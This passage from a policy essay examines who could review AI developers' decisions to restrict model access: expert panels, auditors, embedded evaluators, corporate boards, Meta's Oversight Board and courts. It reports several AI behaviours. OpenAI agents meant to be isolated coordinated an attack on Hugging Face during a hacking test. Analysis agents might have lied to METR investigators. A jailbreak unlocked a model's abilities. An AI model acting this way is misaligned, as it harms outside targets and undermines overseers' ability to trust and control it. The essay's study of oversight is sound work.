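NSABB, which had a broader task, started from a presumption in favour of open communication and considered the harm to countries that would not receive the information. An AI panel could also adapt a principle from the Common Rule, which requires IRBs to check that researchers select their subjects equitably, partly so that vulnerable people do not bear an unfair share of the risks. The panel could ask whether a developer selects its privileged users equitably, so that hospitals and small firms do not bear an unfair share of the danger.

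Local boards would probably lack the expertise to review frontier models. A board at a developer would draw heavily on the company's own staff, and few university boards would include someone able to judge a working exploit. Generalists can still expose weak proposals, as the two careful boards in the undercover test did by asking for documents that should have existed. But such requests alone would not have settled whether Amazon's jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's abilities. A national panel could draw on more specialists, and a public authority should assign its cases so that developers cannot choose a lenient reviewer.

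Reviews may also take too long. About six months passed between the request to NSABB in October 2011 and the government's final decision in April 2012. Unlike a scientific paper, an AI model can be replaced or changed during a review of that length. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview two months after the original, and a developer can also change a model's safeguards during a review, so the panel might end up judging a version that nobody uses any more.

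Under the Common Rule, researchers normally need a board's approval before they change a study, but they can act at once to remove an immediate danger to subjects. An AI panel could similarly let a developer cut off access in an emergency and then require it to justify the restriction within days. Because access to a hosted model can be revoked, the panel could also approve a release provisionally and suspend it if serious misuse followed.

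Releasing downloadable weights resembles publishing a paper, and the developer can usually wait for a careful review. A panel of part-time experts would also be well suited to judging the standing rules for admission to a gated model, which may last through several versions. Disputes over fast-changing safeguards need reviewers who already know the system.

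## External auditors and embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access that at its fullest resembles an employee's. Because they already work there, they do not have to learn the system before judging a dispute about its safeguards. External auditors have a looser connection with the company. Both see evidence that journalists and excluded customers cannot, but so far developers have mainly asked them to look for dangers rather than needless restrictions.

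### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes in detail how audits could work. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, helped write OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2. Some of his 47 co-authors work for groups that specialize in testing models, including METR and Apollo Research. These co-authors know the practical obstacles well, but their employers would gain from more demand for audits.

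The proposed audit covers four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model, for example to carry out cyberattacks. A model may do something that neither its developer nor its users intended. Thieves may steal a model's weights or its users' data. Finally, the way people relate to a model may cause harm, as when someone becomes addicted to it. For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

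The auditor would study the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. An auditor who examined only Fable 5 in June would have missed the less guarded Mythos 5. A finding can also go out of date when the company adds a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Protecting the public service well does little good if a thief can copy the weights from a badly guarded training system. The auditor would therefore look at the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of computing use could reveal a large model that nobody had mentioned.

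*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
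| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some view of the models' inner workings; test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
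| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January only AAL-1 was achievable, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report was one of the first examples. The two highest levels still needed technical research.

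The auditor would choose its own methods and could widen the inquiry if it found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and an arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

In the final report, the auditor would state what it examined, what it left out and why, the assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any repairs it recommends. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

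An auditor could not order the developer to do anything. The paper proposes a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. This body would discipline auditors, but customers, investors, insurers and governments would have to put pressure on developers.

### Auditing an access decision

Audits of this kind are designed to catch developers that are not cautious enough. If a developer withheld every model it trained, an auditor could still criticize it, for example for weak security or careless internal use, but would have no reason to object to the withholding.

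An auditor reviewing a restriction would first check the danger the developer claims. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and look for signs that it selected favourable results. They normally suspect a developer of making a model look safer than it is, but here they would also have to consider whether it made the model look more dangerous, for example by reporting the most alarming of many runs or by giving the model help that a real attacker would lack. They would need to test the model with its safeguards on and off, which even AAL-1 allows.

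The auditor would then run the same tests on other companies' models to see whether the restricted capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic ran such tests itself for Fable, but it had an obvious interest in the result. The auditor's result would also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. A certificate for a restriction could depend on no comparable model being on general sale, so the developer would have to justify the restriction again if a rival released one.

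Checking who gets access depends more on records than on tests. The auditor could use internal records and staff interviews to establish whether the company wrote down its criteria before it chose its partners, and whether each criterion relates to the danger. A preference for large existing customers is much harder to defend than a rule that partners must secure their accounts, which is easy to connect with the risk of theft.

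The auditor would also need to check whether the developer applied its criteria evenly. It could remove the names from a sample of accepted and refused applications and ask a second assessor to decide them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that auditors estimating unequal treatment by small classifiers gained more from extra data than from deeper access to the model. Similarly, the auditor would probably learn more from a long list of admission decisions than from the model's weights. But that list would omit organisations that the developer never invited, because they leave no application. To find them, the auditor would have to draw up its own list of, say, comparable hospitals and ask why the developer had approached only some of them.

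A more serious difficulty is that auditors lack a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no detailed, generally accepted criteria exist even for safety. Auditors can use a company's own commitments instead, but if a company requires its partners to be American, an auditor can confirm only that the partners it admitted are American. Before auditors could judge the requirement itself, a legislature or regulator would have to decide which reasons for excluding people are acceptable.

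An auditor working for a developer would also see only the evidence the developer holds about a government restriction. In June it could have examined Anthropic's tests, the Commerce Department's letter and any notes of the calls with officials, but not the department's own assessment of the risks.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated an attack on Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI afterwards let three investigators into its offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the third came from Redwood Research, under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

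METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reported METR's view that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

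The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request data. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI to choose the records, and they tested whether its selection was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the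 relevant activity on the board. A reviewer of access decisions could similarly pick organisations known to have applied and check whether the developer had handed over a file on each.

The analysis was less reliable. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided some of this problem, though OpenAI might not have allowed it access to the transcripts.

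OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI did limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had contained more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and adjusted emphasis and tone.

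METR also admits that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI computing credits. These disclosures make the findings more believable, but readers cannot tell how much harsher the report would have been if a law had forced OpenAI to cooperate.

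A similar investigation could probably have answered the narrow question about Fable's jailbreak before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. A lot would have depended on who wrote the questions, because Anthropic had little reason to ask how much more a skilled attacker could extract from Fable.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside evaluators. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks,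 and 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of those 179, or 86%. A measure counted as a response only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem counts the same as one that ignored it, so the figure is better evidence of poor disclosure than of inaction. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

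The Belfer Center researchers counted restricting access as one way a developer could respond to a finding. This makes sense in a study of safety hazards, but it lets a developer improve its record by restricting a model that did not need restricting. A fair assessment of access decisions would also have to count the times an outsider found a restriction unjustified and the developer lifted it.

Outsiders produce a minority of the published evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations they cited were the developers' own.

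The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, like those in food, medicine, transport and finance. Under such a procedure, a developer that restricts a model might have to respond publicly to an auditor's criticism by lifting the restriction, narrowing it or explaining why it should stay. The auditor still could not grant anyone access, but an excluded company would at least learn the reason for the restriction.

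### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers traditionally test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but the incident supports it. According to METR, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended for production.

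The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised on 12 September to let evaluators work inside their companies. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said embedded evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak to its employees. It also conceded that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, while METR was to use its own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

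METR's team began receiving access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that six researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

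Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. METR had much weaker rights at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove anything not already public.

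Only METR has this status so far. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, so readers need to know an evaluator's tier to judge how independent it is.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Sam Altman had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company announced that outsiders would test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

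ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's assignment. Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. The four firms can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but only as each evaluation requires.

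Apollo's part will last four months and involve six people, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge what it could have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He is right on the published terms, because evaluators who can see only what an evaluation needs have less freedom to follow an unexpected lead than they would with roughly the access of an employee.

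Embedded evaluators could help with the review of access decisions. Outsiders may not know that a model exists if a company keeps it to itself, but an evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic has a good chance of finding out. The evaluator could also record the reasons for a restriction at the time, before the company knows how the public will react. That record would be much better evidence than an explanation the company prepared later for a critic.

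None of OpenAI's four assignments covers who may use Astra's advanced cyber features. METR has a broader role at Anthropic, where it can assess the company's models, safety practices and approach to risk. It could perhaps comment on a restriction, but it has no duty to investigate one when an excluded organisation complains. Its expertise is in dangerous behaviour by AI models, so it would need help to judge whether Anthropic had treated a regional bank fairly.

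An evaluator who discusses a restriction with colleagues before the company adopts it will also struggle to judge it impartially later. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger body of auditors who are more independent but see less. Access disputes could use both. The embedded evaluator would preserve the evidence and confirm it was complete, and an auditor who took no part in the original discussions would decide whether it justified the restriction.

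### What the law requires

OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the incident did not trigger the reporting duty.

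The White House accord of 29 September contains a broader promise of outside audits. ITPro quoted OpenAI describing its own commitment as one to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A restriction is a safety control, so an assessor could reasonably test whether the limits on Astra's cyber features keep unauthorised users out. OpenAI's description does not cover whether those limits also keep out people who should have access.

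European law goes further on testing. Constantin notes that since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial tests, assess those risks and protect the models against cyberattack. An auditor can check whether developers meet these duties, but the duties concern the harm a model might do, not whether a restriction is fair.

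State laws leave gaps even on safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* compared its four categories of risk with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and found that the two laws fully covered only information security. They partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour, and did not cover harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor who checked only for compliance with these laws would miss much of what the paper recommends that audits examine.

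Lawmakers are increasingly interested in compulsory audits. Goyal and colleagues point to recent laws on audits and related assessments in New York City, California and the EU, and to federal bills that would require audits of frontier developers. To make these audits cover restrictions, a legislature could require developers to record whom they refused and why, and instruct auditors to report unjustified exclusions as well as dangers. It could also let excluded organisations complain directly to the auditor, so that the developer no longer decides which questions the auditor asks.

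## Boards created by the companies themselves

A company can set up its own review board and promise to obey it. Without waiting for a legislature, the company can give the board the power to decide cases, which auditors and embedded evaluators lack. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to check their leaders on safety, but neither body hears complaints from people the company has refused a model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board that rules on users' complaints. Some of the board's members now want AI companies to adopt something similar.

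### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold them to this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Recent choices include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

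When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect. The trust advises the board and the company's leaders, and its single share of a special class of stock, Class T, lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has no vote on releases, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Trustees who objected to an access decision would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them. That power could matter a great deal in a long dispute over the company's direction, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether Fable's safeguards were good enough.

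The trustees may still see useful evidence. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) in force in 2025 required executives to share certain deployment decisions, and the reports behind them, with the directors and the trust before going ahead. The policy gave the trustees notice of a release but no veto over it. The trust is not publicly known to have blocked or reversed a release.

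It is also unclear how secure the trustees are. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took this as a reason to doubt the whole scheme, and noted that the company and some long-standing stockholders could also enforce the trust agreement. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the agreement is not public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found no provision letting stockholders override the trust, so any such power must come from the unpublished agreement.

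### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats, but control of the other three changed. Before the listing, as loops describes, common stockholders elected two directors and investors holding preferred stock elected one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose.

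Public stockholders therefore cannot outvote the founders or remove the trust's directors. This should partly reassure anyone who feared that Wall Street would take over Anthropic's access decisions. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions a reviewer would need to examine. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic's leaders need only their staff's support to overrule the body that is supposed to check them.

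The trust also has to fill its seats to keep its majority on the board. In early October, according to loops, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive could break a tie.

Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, notes that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for board nominations and corporate governance. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills. This committee is a more natural place than the trust to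 review a decision to restrict a model, but its two part-time directors would need technical staff who did not report to the executives under review.

The listing also added to the commercial pressure on Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. These commitments give it a strong reason to sell access to its best models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure".

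It would be hard to show that he had broken this promise. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the filing leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The company's official purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could have cited that purpose equally well for withholding Mythos Preview from the public or for releasing it.

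### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases. In September 2024 the company made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major models, and it could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

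OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee became part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and the foundation's directors choose the committee's members. Under the restructuring, the committee can require safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Kolter gave up any seat on the company's board but can observe its meetings. This separation is limited because most of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company.

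Shortly after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the committee influenced a decision like shelving GPT-6.1 Astra unless OpenAI discloses it.

The committee is closer to being a reviewer than Anthropic's trust is, because it can examine a particular model and halt its release. But that power would not help legitimate researchers whom Astra's cyber limits had kept out.

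### How developers' frameworks score on oversight

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores with the relevant quotations and their reasoning, so a developer can dispute any score.

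Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Board oversight falls under risk governance, which also covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 75% overall, so most developers could do much better by copying commitments competitors have already made.

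Stelling and colleagues found that few people inside these companies have a documented duty to resist the chief executive. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

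The scores show whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not how well the commitment works, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. The criteria also came from industries where the main worry is accidents. A developer could meet them and still choose its privileged users arbitrarily.

### Earlier ethics boards

Technology companies have a mixed record with review bodies they create themselves. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Google shut down an AI advisory council one week after announcing it, amid objections to some of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. By contrast, an internal review committee at DeepMind played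 a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins.

Schuett and colleagues break the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. They suggest that the board's responsibilities could include overseeing model releases. It could write the company's release strategy, review the risks of a particular model, or commission an outside review. With enough power, it could also delay or veto a deployment. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

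A board could also receive complaints from employees, which would help with models that a company keeps for internal use and that outsiders never hear of. The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who worried about unreleased models in November took their concerns to a journalist. Schuett and colleagues think a trusted board could protect such people, for example by passing their reports to the directors, but they call the role delicate because mishandling it could make things worse.

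### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta announced its Oversight Board after years of criticism over which content it left up or took down. It funds the board through a trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back, but the board will eventually need more. The company picked the first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members with them. Since then, the board has had the main role in choosing new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, told Lawfare that the board has 20 members.

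A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which to hear. According to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the board decides a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, and its decisions can take months, although it can move faster when it wants to.

Yoshino compares the board's work to judicial review. Members treat Meta's content rules like statutes and check whether the company followed them, then whether its decision complies with international human rights law. Under that law, a restriction on speech must be based on a clear rule, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

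Meta must obey the board's ruling on whether a post stays up. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can reject. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta had adopted about 75% in whole or in part. That is the board's own count, which does not distinguish major reforms from small concessions.

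The board's best-known case resembles an access decision. Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol and asked the board to review its decision. The board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not allow for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a definite penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. A board for AI could have treated Mythos Preview the same way, accepting that the model was dangerous in April but requiring Anthropic to say what would end the restriction.

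### January 2025

Meta's policy changes in January 2025 showed the limits of its Oversight Board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of its fact-checking programmes and weakened rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. He had reportedly consulted only a handful of people at Meta. A co-chair of the board said the changes came as a surprise.

The next month a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and civil society groups urged the board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The coalition argued that the board had no real power. The board's co-chairs replied that they were investigating how the changes affected current cases and would keep issuing binding decisions.

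Meta had not defied a ruling, and the board could still protect individual users. But in Yoshino's comparison of the board to a court, Meta is still the legislature, so it can respond to decisions it dislikes by changing the rules the board applies. The board can object under human rights law, but its advice on general policy does not bind Meta.

The board has also struggled to change policy on AI-generated content. In September 2026 it called Meta's rules on this content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", after two cases about manipulated videos of real people. Meta removed one of the videos only after the board got involved. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* notes that Meta had not agreed to many of the board's recommendations on AI labels in other recent cases.

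### The board's proposal for AI companies

Members of the board spent much of 2026 urging AI companies to create similar institutions. In July, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos 2026) proposed bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Each body would have irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and a duty to act. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could not remove them without cause. The company would have to obey some of the body's decisions and respond publicly to all of its decisions and advice. The body would also need a standard that the company could not change whenever convenient, such as human rights law or a charter the company had committed to in advance.

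They call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise it for operating in near-total secrecy. Its trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it easier to drop an awkward member than fixed terms of several years would. They also cite another board member, Suzanne Nossel, who argues that the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out principles for its Claude models has no means of enforcement and does not recognise users' rights.

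In September, Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) drew on her experience at the Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October, the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

The Oversight Board's members have experience that few other people have, but they also stand to gain, because the board relies on Meta for funding and work for another company could bring it new money and more credibility. As of July, no other company had publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

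The board's first research project outside social media tested how ten models, including one of Meta's, handled requests for political criticism. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. They often cited local laws as a reason to refuse, even though the researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws did not apply.

The board recommended that AI companies publicly disclose and explain their responses to government requests that affect what models produce, including requests made before deployment. If developers applied the same rule to requests that affect access to models, OpenAI would have had to publish the White House's request about GPT-5.6 and its reasons for complying. Such disclosure would be valuable even without a board to rule on the company's response.

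### Could such a board review access decisions?

A company board would be best suited to disputes over individual admissions. A hospital that Anthropic had turned away from Project Glasswing could appeal, and the board could compare its application with those of the organisations that got in. The board would receive far fewer cases than Meta's Oversight Board, so it might be able to hear every serious appeal. A wrong ruling would also do limited damage, because Anthropic could revoke the hospital's access if the hospital misused the model.

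A company-created board could serve those whom national institutions ignore. An African bank left out of Glasswing, for example, has no obvious American or European authority to turn to. A developer could give that bank a right of appeal by writing it into the board's charter. But the charter could not override export controls, so the board could not order Anthropic to admit a company that the Commerce Department had barred.

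The three-part test from human rights law would work reasonably well as a standard, even though the board developed its practice in cases about speech. A board applying the test to Mythos Preview would ask whether Anthropic had clear rules for admission, whether it was really trying to prevent attacks, and whether a narrower restriction would have been enough. The test would not establish how dangerous the model was, so the members would also need their own technical experts and a contractual right to Anthropic's test results.

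Yoshino and Lemos argue, correctly, that companies can set up oversight faster than legislators can. But a board that is set up quickly may still decide cases slowly, and one that took months would have missed the June dispute over Fable and Mythos 5. A company board would also have had no power over the Commerce Department. It could have examined only Anthropic's own actions, such as shutting off every customer.

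The most serious objection is that the company writes the board's mandate. The company might let a board decide which banks may use a model but keep the power to withhold the next model from everyone. It could also end a gated programme after losing too many appeals, just as Meta could change the rules its board had interpreted. An essay in Just Security that favours a layered system of boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils concedes that Meta's board has flaws, "not least its origin in the company".

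A developer could reduce this problem by giving up some control in the charter. It could promise to submit every restriction on a frontier model to the board, including a decision to keep a model for internal use, and to delay any change to its admission rules until the board had published an opinion. It could also fund the board several years in advance and commit to a renewal date well before the money ran out. The charter would still need an exception for emergencies. Few companies would volunteer for all of this unless their competitors did too, so developers would probably have to adopt such a charter together.

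## Courts and ombudsmen

A developer writes the charter of its own review board but has no such control over a court. Judges can order a government department to lift a restriction and make both sides produce documents. However, court cases are slow and expensive, and a judge decides only whether a restriction was lawful, not whether it was justified. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints free of charge, can consider fairness as well as legality but usually cannot issue binding orders.

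### Suing the government

To sue in an American federal court, a claimant must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government's decision caused and that a ruling could put right. Users can have standing even when the government's order is directed at someone else. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to ban WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, on national-security grounds. A group of American users sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the ban before it took effect. She ruled that the users had raised serious questions about whether the ban violated their freedom of speech, and that they would suffer more from the ban than the government would from a delay. She accepted that the government had a serious interest in security, but found little evidence that banning the app for every American would serve it.

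In an ordinary case against a federal agency, the court applies the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It asks whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure, and gave a reasoned explanation supported by the record, which is the material the agency considered when it decided. If the explanation is inadequate, the decision is "arbitrary and capricious" and the court can set it aside. The court therefore wouldn't have to work out how dangerous a model was to find that a department had failed to justify shutting it down.

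Judges defer more to officials on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with users' data. Congress had passed that law after years of concern about the app. One department issued the June order against Anthropic about a day after a warning from one company, so a court would have had much less official judgement to defer to.

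### What the Export Control Reform Act rules out

The June order also had a legal protection that most agency decisions lack. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Act from the APA, including its provisions on judicial review. A company that receives an export-control letter therefore cannot use the APA to ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary or to complain that the department failed to consult the public.

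Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court reached this conclusion about a similar exemption in an earlier export law.

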